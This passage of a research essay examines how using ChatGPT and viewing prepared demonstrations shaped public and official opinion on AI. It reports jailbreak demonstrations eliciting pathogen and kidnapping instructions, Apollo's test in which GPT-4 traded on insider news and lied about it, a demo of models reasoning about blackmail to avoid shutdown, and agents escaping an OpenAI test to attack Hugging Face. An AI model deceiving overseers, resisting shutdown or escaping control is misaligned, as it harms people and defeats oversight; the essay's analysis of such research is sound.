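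Haslberger and his co-authors preregistered their predictions that users would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI. Both predictions failed, so it is hard to suspect them of arranging the result they wanted.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia also predicted that users would support more generous social policies, and the results partly supported this. Support for state-funded training rose by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for unemployment benefits rose less, by amounts that chance might explain. In the summary of the journal version (2025), they claim an effect only on "activating" policies, which help people back into work. They think users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who might lose. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, so it deserves less confidence than the figures.

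At the end of the survey, the researchers asked for written opinions on AI and jobs. Thirty-seven people in the ChatGPT group apparently had the chatbot write theirs, so the researchers excluded those answers. The remaining users emphasized the limits of the technology slightly more, and the need to deal with job losses slightly less, than the people who had worked without it. Using ChatGPT to fix emails for an afternoon can evidently make a person less afraid of it and less impressed by it.

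The experiment has limitations. The researchers chose the tasks to show off what the chatbot could do, so the session was partly a staged demonstration. They asked for opinions minutes after the tasks and did not check later whether the change had lasted. Two-thirds of the participants were men, and about four-fifths had degrees.

Most of the comparison group had also seen ChatGPT before. Some 30% of the participants used it at least once a week, while 23% had an account but said they never used it. The experiment therefore compares people who had just used ChatGPT for half an hour with people who mostly had an older impression of it, rather than users with non-users. Haslberger and colleagues think the effect would have been larger on complete novices, who would have found it more novel. That is plausible, but they could not test it.

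*Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) cautions that few workplaces had adopted these tools in the summer of 2023, and that people may fear more for their own jobs once it becomes clearer who is losing out.

### The chatbot and AI at large

Three months earlier, in April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues tested whether a good impression of one chatbot spreads to AI in general. In their study, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (2025), some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, as the free ChatGPT was, and the rest had none.

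The people who talked to the chatbot feared it less, enjoyed it more, and formed a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities. Their fear of AI fell in some familiar and concrete areas, such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI might do for society stayed the same.

This seems to conflict with the British experiment, whose users became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, a very abstract fear. The conflict may only reflect the size of the samples. The British drop, from 48.8% to 38.6%, is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. If Schmidt's team had about 110 people in each group, they would have detected an effect of that size roughly one time in three. Their null results on AI at large therefore rule out a big change, but not one the size of the British drop.

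In *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), participants used the unaltered ChatGPT in a laboratory for three 20-minute sessions, and the researchers varied how participants used it. Using ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI, and the effect was strongest among those who explored it with some guidance and no practical goal. These participants also moved towards what the researchers call solutionism, a belief that technology will solve all the world's major problems, and some of that belief was uncritical.

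Schmidt's participants became more realistic, while Flaßhoff's became less so. Both results can be right, because talking to a chatbot gives a person good evidence about what it can do today and almost none about what its successors will do. A user may therefore correct a mistaken idea of what AI can do now and still become too optimistic about its future. Many people also explored ChatGPT without a practical goal in December 2022, when they asked it for poems and recipes. If the laboratory result carries over, those first weeks would have produced more enthusiasts than critics.

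### When an algorithm is the boss

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them, and a field experiment in the United States tested whether this changes their political views. In February 2023, two researchers hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first asked the workers how far governments should let algorithms, rather than officials, make decisions on matters such as police patrols, parole and food stamps. They also described two further jobs, one paying $3 and one $1, and asked the workers which they would prefer.

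Three days later, the workers who returned were told whether they had got the better job and whether a computer algorithm or a named member of staff had made the decision. In fact, both were assigned at random, and all the workers then did the same task, rating the tone of experts' comments. Four to seven days after that, what appeared to be an unrelated employer asked the questions about government again, and 1,502 workers answered.

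Workers who believed that an algorithm had assigned their jobs were less satisfied and put in less effort. Some who had lost the better job complained that a program could not know what they were capable of. Yet the algorithm had no detectable effect on what workers thought governments should do with AI, whether it gave them the better job or the worse one. Their views did shift when the job had them read experts' comments on AI rather than comments on fashion.

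This result shows a causal effect of being judged by a program, not of using one, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT. Still, it is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that a personal encounter with AI changes people's views of that situation but not of AI more broadly. Similarly, political scientists have noticed that people seldom connect their own finances or health with government policy until newspapers or politicians do it for them. In the spring of 2023, newspapers were connecting people's experience of ChatGPT with policy every day.

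### People who chose to use it

The best evidence on the same people before and after ChatGPT's release comes from Denmark, and it is correlational. In the spring of 2022, a health survey there asked whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. In 2024 it asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 5,899 who answered both times, 1,195 (about 20%) had used it.

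Using ChatGPT seems to have had the most effect on people who had no opinion. Among those who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of those who went on to use ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who did not. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the researchers estimated that the odds of this change were about three times higher for users. They found no sign that use made people who already had an opinion more positive or more negative.

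The Danish figures also show why such comparisons can mislead. In 2022, 62% of the people who would later try ChatGPT already thought the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, against 35% of those who would not. Anyone who surveyed these Danes only in 2024 could easily have attributed to ChatGPT a 27-point gap that existed before its release. The panel avoids that mistake by comparing people who began with the same answer, but it cannot remove every difference between them. Undecided people who then try a chatbot are probably more curious about technology than those who never do, and that curiosity alone might have made them more favourable.

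The group was also unusual. About half had diabetes, the users averaged 61 years old and the others 66, and only 13% of the users used ChatGPT often. Without the statistical weights that make the group resemble the general population, the results showed that undecided users had also become more likely to see mainly risks. The safest reading is that people who tried ChatGPT were more likely to make up their minds, in most cases favourably.

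Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, surveyed a large group of American adults and found that concern about AI varied with previous use of a language model, gender, trust in science, and a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation. A single survey cannot separate the effect of using a model from people's reasons for trying it, and the Danish gap of 27 points suggests that those reasons matter a lot.

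### Firmer opinions

Two older psychological theories help explain how using an AI system might affect a person in ways that hearing about one does not.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna argued that people hold an attitude more firmly, and act on it more consistently, if they formed it through direct experience. Fazio had already tested the idea with Dennis Regan during a housing shortage at Cornell University, which put some new students in temporary beds. These students and their properly housed classmates had similar opinions of the shortage, but the opinions of the students in temporary beds better predicted whether they would act on it, such as by signing a petition.

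The theory is about how strongly people hold an attitude and does little to predict which attitude they will form. Applied to ChatGPT, it predicts that a senator who has used the chatbot may be as worried as one who has only read about it, but is more likely to attend a hearing. In Denmark, among people who thought in 2022 that the benefits outweighed the risks, those who had used ChatGPT had about a third of the odds of slipping back into "don't know" compared with those who hadn't. That fits the theory, but people who try new technology may simply have firmer opinions about it anyway. None of the chatbot experiments reports how firmly people held their new views or whether they acted on them.

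### Why a user may never see the danger

The other theory concerns rare events. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them by trying. The second group could press buttons on a screen to sample the payoffs from two options for as long as they liked before choosing one for real money. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. Those who sampled did the opposite, partly because they usually stopped after about fifteen tries, often without having seen the rare outcome.

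Suppose that a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of every 1,000, and that a typical user has 50 conversations with it. The chance of never meeting the harmful advice is

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95.

About 95 users in 100 therefore see nothing wrong. If they judge only by their own experience, they will estimate the risk as zero. The other five or so see the fault at least once, and most of them will estimate the risk as one in 50, which is twenty times its true value. The average of these estimates is about right, but nearly everyone in a survey of users will have been reassured.

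With ten million users, the same chatbot would hold 500 million conversations and give harmful advice in about 500,000 of them, enough for newspapers, lawyers and regulators to find many cases. A person who learns about the chatbot from the news hears about these cases and very little about the rest. So users and news readers can form opposite opinions of the same product without either being careless. This might partly explain why Americans who had never used ChatGPT grew more worried in 2023.

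The worst dangers are harder to encounter than the one in this example. The catastrophic harms discussed at Bletchley had almost no chance of occurring in an ordinary conversation in 2023, however many conversations a person had. Someone who chats with a program for a year sees almost only its normal behaviour.

Users do learn about common faults. ChatGPT made things up often enough for people to notice, which is probably why Schmidt's participants became more realistic about it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, found a similar divide in what Americans know. They gave 960 people everyday stories about an imaginary chatbot and asked what might go wrong and who should deal with it. Most people knew about failures that appear in the answers, such as invented facts, but they often did not know about failures that begin earlier,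 when developers collect and use data improperly or decide to release a system.

Li and colleagues did not compare users with non-users, so their survey cannot show that using a chatbot causes the blind spot. It does support their point that someone can use the tool well and know little about how companies make it. They also cite an earlier survey on ChatGPT, in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. One of the Italian regulator's objections in March 2023 was that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for its training data, a problem users could not have discovered by chatting with ChatGPT.

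### How far use could have moved a country

The British experiment allows a very rough estimate of how much first-hand use could have changed national opinion in 2023. While recruiting participants that April and May, YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and 6,124 of them (18%) said they had. Pew found the same share among American adults that July.

If using ChatGPT lowers the share of people who see AI as a serious threat to humanity by 10.2 points, and 18% of the population has used it, the change in the whole population is

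0.18 × (−10.2) ≈ −1.8 points.

Given the experiment's margin of error, this estimate could range from −0.7 to −2.9. The same calculation for support for government limits on AI gives −1.5 points.

Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI grew by 14 points in the eight months to August 2023. The estimate has the opposite sign and is about an eighth of the size. If it were right, everything else in those months would have had to raise concern by about 16 points to offset the people ChatGPT had reassured.

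The local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed provide a harsher test, since they may well have used ChatGPT more than other people did. Their support for regulation rose by 18 points, whereas the British result would predict a fall of about 8 points if all of them had tried ChatGPT by the summer of 2023.

These calculations are only illustrative, because the questions differ. Thinking that AI threatens humanity is a stronger view than feeling more concerned than excited about it, and wanting to limit "some forms" of AI is not quite the same as agreeing that the government should regulate it. The calculations also apply a result from British account holders, most of them male graduates, to Americans in general, and they assume that an opinion recorded a few minutes after a task lasts for months. If first-time users changed their views twice as much as the participants did, the estimate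 would be about −3.7 points, which is still small and negative.

The Danish panel allows a check within a single country. If ChatGPT caused the whole difference between the undecided people who used it and those who did not, it raised the share of the 226 undecided users who came to see mainly benefits by 15 points. That is about 34 people, or 0.6% of the panel. Over the same two years, the share of the whole panel who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%. Use was again too rare, and its effect too small, to determine the overall trend.

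All of these estimates leave out ChatGPT's effect on people who hear about it from others. A teacher who catches a pupil handing in an essay by ChatGPT may complain to ten people who have never used it. A columnist may try it for an hour and alarm a hundred thousand readers. Experiments treat participants as if they never talked to anyone else, so they measure only how using a chatbot affects the user.

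### From indifference to attention

The experiments measured what people thought of AI, but ChatGPT may have mattered more by getting them to think about it at all. Someone who had never thought about AI might spend a few hours with ChatGPT in January 2023 and come away fairly pleased. Now interested, she might read articles about AI that she would have skipped a year earlier, and by August be worried by what she read.

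An ordinary survey experiment is almost certain to miss this. Everyone in the British study, including the people who worked without ChatGPT, spent about half an hour on a questionnaire about AI, so they were all paying attention to AI by the time they reached the policy questions. The researchers had tried a version with a group that heard nothing about AI beforehand, but dropped it because that group gave poorer answers and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway.

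The limited evidence gives the idea some support. In Denmark, the clearest difference between users and non-users was that users more often had an opinion. In the United States, the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found that workers who use AI heavily were more likely than light users to turn a general worry about jobs into a worry about their own. It said that familiarity "brings the matter home", but the finding is correlational, and heavy users may have jobs that AI is better at doing. The British participants, by contrast, were no more afraid for their jobs after using ChatGPT, though half an hour with a chatbot in 2023 is very different from relying on one at work.

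ChatGPT may have influenced officials more by drawing their attention to AI than by alarming them. A member of Congress can ask for a briefing or give AI higher priority without being frightened, and people close to the Biden White House mostly described ChatGPT as making an existing concern urgent. Fazio and Zanna's theory would also predict more action from people who had tried the chatbot, whatever they thought of it.

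Officials who pay attention to AI still need a view on what to do about it before they pass a law. If trying ChatGPT affected officials as it did the British participants, making them more interested in AI and a little less keen to limit it, then use alone would have led them to fund AI and train workers more readily than to license models. Britain's early decision to pay for its own models is roughly what one might expect from people who had tried the product and liked it. Support for restrictions seems to have required something else, such as the warnings British ministers heard later that spring.

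To test whether using a chatbot draws people's attention to AI as a political issue, researchers could lend one to randomly chosen people for some weeks without mentioning politics. They would later ask everybody, including people who weren't lent one, an open question, such as which problems the government should deal with first. If the borrowers named AI more often than the others, the difference would measure the effect on attention. Researchers have mostly lost the chance to run this test on new users in rich countries, because so many people there already use chatbots.

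Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, in *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, have designed an experiment that would partly test how encountering AI affects people's views, with 3,000 participants in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Some will watch a video of experts predicting what AI will do to the economy, and some a video that simulates meeting AI as a colleague or a competitor. The researchers expect the experts to have more influence on views about abstract aims, such as steering how the technology develops, and the personal encounter to have more influence on views about concrete help for people who lose out. But the encounter is still a video prepared by researchers, and they will ask participants which policies they prefer, not whether they would have thought of AI unprompted.

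## Demonstrations and briefings prepared for officials

Officials also learn about AI from demonstrations, briefings, test results or stories that someone has selected for them. That person can show them rare, dangerous behaviour that an ordinary chatbot user will probably never see, but the officials have to trust the selection.

The US Congress relies heavily on outsiders for such evidence. Noveck (2025), in written testimony to the House, reported that committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise in Congress's own research, audit and budget offices has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Some Senate offices forbid their staff to use AI at all, according to the news site NOTUS, so a prepared demonstration may be the only time those aides see a model working in the office. Senator Bernie Sanders told NOTUS that people cannot understand AI without getting a sense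 of the technology. He had filmed himself questioning Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy and data centres, and released the video, which gave viewers a curated demonstration.

### Private showings in Washington

Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, former colleagues at a property software company, founded the non-profit CivAI in 2023 to show people what AI can do. Hansen told Pluribus News that ChatGPT had been their "wake-up call". They have shown their software to state legislators, police officers and staff at NIST, the American standards agency.

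By early 2026, CivAI had given about two dozen private showings of an app to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes how the app got two older models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, to produce what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The viewer could click on any step for an explanation. CivAI does not offer the app to the public.

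Hiregowdara told TIME that he gave a demonstration to senior staff at a congressional office that works on national security. Lobbyists from a large AI company had visited two weeks earlier and said that safeguards prevented the behaviour he showed, and he said the staff were shocked to see it. Hiregowdara was describing the success of his own presentation, and the lobbyists may have meant their newest models, which are better at resisting such tricks.

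The TIME reporter acknowledged being unable to tell whether the instructions would work. Hiregowdara said independent biologists and virologists had found them "by and large correct". Google said it had not been able to review the research and so could not verify it, and Anthropic's own trials had put its model below the company's threshold for danger. CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible" because people can interact with it themselves. That is fair for a faked voice, which anyone can hear, but much less fair for a recipe that nobody in the room can check.

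In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a briefing for White House officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and he told the officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

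The tubes made an abstract risk easy to picture. But they came from an expert, so they could not show whether a novice would have got as far with the chatbot's help. In his *Written Statement* to one of Chuck Schumer's forums, Casagrande (2023) said that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, was working on such questions with the companies that made the models.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, write that the test tubes sent security officials a powerful message. They also criticize people working on AI safety for concentrating too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and too little on chemical weapons, explosives and hostile states. They do not blame the test tubes for this, but a memorable prop can help one scenario crowd out the others.

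Some organisers let officials operate the software themselves. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held an exhibition on Capitol Hill where Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that made fake audio and designed viruses. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, the group said it was confident the event would help motivate Congress to legislate. Congress has not passed the kind of broad AI law the group wanted.

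In April 2026 a counterterrorism research centre at the Department of Homeland Security invited all members of the House to a closed session with AI models without their usual safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to Nickel (2026) in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*.

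The centre's researchers had also asked two models to plan an attack on a national celebration. The ordinary model refused and the one with its refusals disabled complied, which shows what the safeguards do. A quick answer, though startling, does not show that the plan would work or that a search engine could not have supplied it. The organisers also hid the models' names, so members could not tell whose safeguards had failed.

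It is hard to trace a policy to any one of these sessions. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that directs a group of agencies to monitor how scientists use AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan had included a similar warning a year earlier, and OpenAI had recently been briefing the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CivAI's demonstrations were at most one of several influences on the policy.

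### Ten minutes at Bletchley

Two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced 10-minute demonstrations for the attending ministers on four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It hoped to convince them that governments had to act together before companies built more capable systems. These were staged demonstrations in the Franck Report's sense, with a chosen audience and a political purpose.

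Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, supplied one of the demonstrations. BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* describes how GPT-4 played a trader at an invented investment firm. Its colleagues told it that the firm was struggling, then gave it secret news of a merger and reminded it that trading on such news was illegal. After another message about the firm's troubles, the model bought the shares. When someone asked whether it had used the secret news, it denied doing so. The model did this consistently in repeated tests.

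GPT-4 was already on sale, but an ordinary user would have been very unlikely to see it behave this way. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said his team had to look for the scenario, and that the behaviour was "more of an accident" than a plot. He did not think current models could deceive people in any way that mattered, but he worried that models released soon might. Delegates therefore still had to imagine the dangerous system, although they now had a concrete example to start from.

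A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament says the demonstrations and a discussion paper showed delegates how urgent the risks were. It says delegates found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in ability particularly pressing, and these correspond to three of the taskforce's four themes. However, the government was describing the success of its own event, and the statement also acknowledges that participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

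The taskforce's demonstrations may have strengthened delegates' support for the summit's main agreements, but probably did not produce them. The taskforce gave the demonstrations on 1 November, the day the government published the Bletchley Declaration, so they can hardly have shaped a text that diplomats had already negotiated. A week later Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told a committee of MPs that its main results were the declaration, the scientific report, the agreement on testing and the promise of two more summits (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Officials had planned the testing session before the summit opened.

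### Mythos Preview: testers inside, the public outside

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that nearly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, initially received access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, including power and water companies.

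The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and three congressional committees held or requested briefings, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. The testing reportedly went ahead despite an administration directive and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

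Government testers had more freedom than an audience at a demonstration because they could choose their own questions. Clifford told the MPs in 2023 that this mattered because private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. He added that Britain's agreements with companies gave its testers access without logging, so the companies could not use the testers' prompts in later models.

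The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Trump's officials once rejected oversight of unreleased AI tools but embraced it because of the new models' hacking ability. Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, after weeks of hesitation and objections from industry. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public version of a similar model with stricter safeguards, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

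On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to both models, citing possible ways around the safeguards. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply and could not separate the affected users in time, so it switched off both models worldwide. The government used export controls because it had no power to license a model. Two weeks later, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government had allowed some American firms access to Mythos.

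Few other demonstrations had such quick results. The June directive came nine weeks after the announcement on 7 April, although the directive was about models that people were already using. Anthropic's decision to announce a powerful system but withhold it came closer than ChatGPT's launch to the Franck Report's idea of showing restraint. The company may have had other motives. The News International gives the model's high running costs as another reason for limiting access, and warning that a product is dangerously good also advertises it.

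Restricted access also left other governments dependent on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency to join the programme, but the agency lost its place after the June order. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute had recognised a similar problem with its own tests of more than 30 models, because it had mostly shared the results with government and the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it decided to publish a selection because the public needed to understand how fast AI was improving.

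### Experiments on stories, statistics and simulated experience

Experiments can separate the effect of prepared evidence from that of other events at the time. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI policy, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. They then recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

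Compared with the plain description, the stories raised engagement by 34% and the expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Offices also responded equally well whether the email presented AI as a matter of ethics or of technological competition. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, as did those in legislatures with more professional staff and resources.

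This is rare evidence from legislative offices rather than the public. However, it measures attention through clicks, not whether a legislator, or the aide who opened the email, changed their mind.

Another experiment, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, tested concern directly. Participants read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or a harmful chatbot. The story either described a single victim or gave the scale of the problem in statistics. Both versions made readers more concerned, but the single-victim version had a larger effect, apparently because readers found it more vivid.

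The most persuasive story, about the victim of a chemical weapon that AI had helped design, was the only invented one. The others came from news reports. This is a problem for anyone using stories to inform officials, because a story can persuade without being true. The persuasiveness of stories about victims may also help explain why the Take It Down Act, whose supporters campaigned with teenage victims, passed when broader bills did not. The worst risks discussed at Bletchley have no victims yet, so any story about their victims has to be invented.

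*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could give people something closer to experience. A program asked participants about their lives, then helped them write a story in which a policy problem affected them personally. One group spent about six minutes writing about a medical appointment that cuts to research training had delayed by 14 months. A second group read an expert's story on the same issue, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants, and the second, on cyberattacks against satellites, had 894.

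The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

| Topic | How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | How close it felt, against unrelated writing | Policy support, against the expert's story | Policy support, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.36 | +0.80 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Satellite cyberattacks | +0.38 | +0.90 | +0.54 | +0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 puts the average participant above about 70% of the comparison group, while an effect of 0.16 puts them above only 56%. Chance could easily explain the effect of 0.10.

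The writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it increased support for protecting satellites much more than support for funding science. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because protecting satellites is less divisive. They also asked more questions about satellites, so the two results are not strictly comparable. In the science experiment, the program changed the policy views of people who knew little about the issue and had almost no effect on the rest.

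The comparison with the expert's story is also imperfect for science. The expert wrote about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, while the participants wrote about bad news of their own, so some of the difference may come from the plot rather than the personal details.

Neither topic was AI, and the audiences were ordinary people rather than officials. Still, the results suggest that organisers should not assume that making a danger feel real will win support for a particular remedy. Crisis exercises for officials face the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one in Washington in which participants read about AI risks and then worked through an invented emergency.

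### Showing a danger to someone who rejects the premise

People who worry about catastrophic AI have argued over whether demonstrations can persuade committed sceptics. Those who doubt it point out that a program does only what its code, training and instructions lead it to do. A sceptic who understands programs can therefore inspect any alarming demonstration and conclude that the result was bound to happen. If nothing surprised her, she has no reason to change her mind. Even behaviour she would not have predicted may look obvious afterwards.

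A sceptic could say that Apollo's researchers had nearly guaranteed the result of their trading experiment by giving the model a struggling firm, an illegal tip and the means to use it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thought the result had not surprised OpenAI.

People also doubt the danger for different reasons. Someone who believes that AI will never be very capable can change her mind after seeing a capable system, as many people seem to have done after ChatGPT's release. Others believe that no company would launch a dangerous system, or that the government would stop it. These are claims about how people will behave, so no laboratory demonstration can refute them, and perhaps only a real disaster could.

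One reply is that the demonstrations failed because they were weak. A person might accept the chemistry of gunpowder but still laugh at the idea that a small metal object could hurt him from across a field, until he saw one fired at a target. Franck's committee had similar confidence in the desert explosion it proposed. This reply works well for doubts about what a machine can do, but not for doubts about what companies and governments will do.

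Another reply is that the demonstration is for people who would have predicted a different result, so the presenter need not persuade the experts in the audience. Presenters can make it fairer by quoting sceptics' earlier predictions, so that everyone can see whether the result contradicts them. Quoting these predictions seems the best answer to the problem of hindsight, although none of the Washington demonstrations appears to have done so.

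Some sceptics accept the demonstration but reject the law that the presenter wants. They may be right, because evidence that a model can misbehave does not establish that a licence or a pause would help. Demanding a demonstration is also useful, because some people would invent dangers if they could gain political power just by announcing them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence on whose views change after a talk. Soares, whose institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, spoke at Harvard and then answered counterarguments from Kestin. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees who estimated the risk both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts,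 two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The speaker helped to write the study, there was no comparison group, and ten experts are too few to prove anything. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so it probably included few people who rejected the premise. Even so, the result matches the As-If Machine's larger effects on people who knew less. Most legislators are closer to newcomers than to experts on AI. This is encouraging for anyone preparing a demonstration, but it is also a reason for care, because newcomers are less able to spot a misleading one.

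### Public use and prepared evidence compared

| | Public release, as with ChatGPT | Evidence prepared for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Tens of millions of people within two months | Small audiences: about two dozen showings of CivAI's app, and about 200 organisations with Mythos Preview |
| Cost | Free for officials, with the company paying | Expert time for every audience |
| Control of the message | Users choose the questions | The presenter usually chooses |
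| Credibility | People see the answers for themselves | Depends on the presenter, and on whether anyone can check |
| Risks it can show | Common faults, such as invented facts | Rare or dangerous behaviour, and hints of future systems |

CivAI's two dozen showings would have reached fewer than one in twenty of the 535 members of Congress, even if each had been for a different member's office. The small number matters less if it includes the right committee chair, and a private showing can be arranged for that person, whereas ChatGPT reached officials only if they happened to try it.

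The cost of preparing evidence favours groups with money or a strong motive, and companies have both. TIME describes a forum that Anthropic held for decision makers at Washington's main railway station as an advertisement for the company's technical skill and good intentions. The congressional staff who heard from lobbyists and CivAI within two weeks were lucky to get both sides. Staff who heard from only one would have had little reason to doubt what they were told.

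Public interactive demonstrations are a partial remedy. CivAI has put some on its website, including one in which leading models reason about using blackmail to avoid being shut down. Visitors can explore these in their own time without an invitation, but CivAI still chose the scenarios.

The credibility of prepared evidence also depends on the kind of danger. A software flaw is relatively easy to prove because an engineer can confirm it in the code, which may be one reason officials responded so quickly to Mythos. A recipe for a pathogen is much harder to prove, since the only complete test would be to make the pathogen, so officials have to rely on experts who may disagree. Loss of control is harder still. Apollo had to make up a company to show even a mild version of it, and Apollo's own chief executive did not think the model could do much harm.

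## Two later surprises, DeepSeek in 2025 and the Hugging Face attack in 2026

ChatGPT's effect on policy is hard to separate from that of everything else that happened in 2023. Two later events offer a comparison, because nobody arranged them to influence policy either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot, and millions of people downloaded it within days. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. People could try DeepSeek, as they had ChatGPT, but could only read about the attack.

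### A chatbot at the top of the chart

DeepSeek released its model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI. The inauguration overshadowed the release, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry* (2025). Over the following weekend the chatbot overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday, 27 January, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value, and Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries".

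People who tried DeepSeek saw a program that wrote fluently and gave them no obvious reason to fear it. Fluent writing was familiar by then, and the news was the program's cost and the company's home country. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported that the chatbot's popularity seemed to have shattered a common belief that building such systems took many billions of dollars. Meyer (2025) wrote that the White House looked as surprised as investors, only days after Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Officials were probably reacting more to the download chart and the stock market than to conversations with the chatbot.

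Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, reports that Trump was alarmed but also thought faster and cheaper ways of building AI were a good thing.

### Restrictions on one app

Several governments quickly restricted DeepSeek. The US Navy banned it, according to Vita Gazette. Texas barred it from state-issued devices on 31 January, and Australia barred it from federal government devices on 4 February. In Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced a bill to ban it from US government devices. Congress had set a precedent in December 2022, when it banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from federal devices.

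On 28 January the Garante, the Italian data protection authority that had stopped ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek's two companies what information they used for training and how they told people about data taken from websites. It gave them 20 days to reply (Garante privacy, 2025). They replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called this "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, according to its press release from the same day, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025).

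The Garante took four months to act on ChatGPT but only ten days to act on DeepSeek. Experience probably helped, because its officials now knew what to ask a chatbot company. The answer from the companies behind DeepSeek also left little to negotiate, whereas OpenAI had cooperated. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, says the order was based on the secrecy of DeepSeek's data handling.

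All these measures addressed who controlled the app and what happened to people's data, not what language models can do. An official who gave up DeepSeek could still use an American chatbot of similar ability if their office allowed it.

### Why a similar launch led to calls for speed

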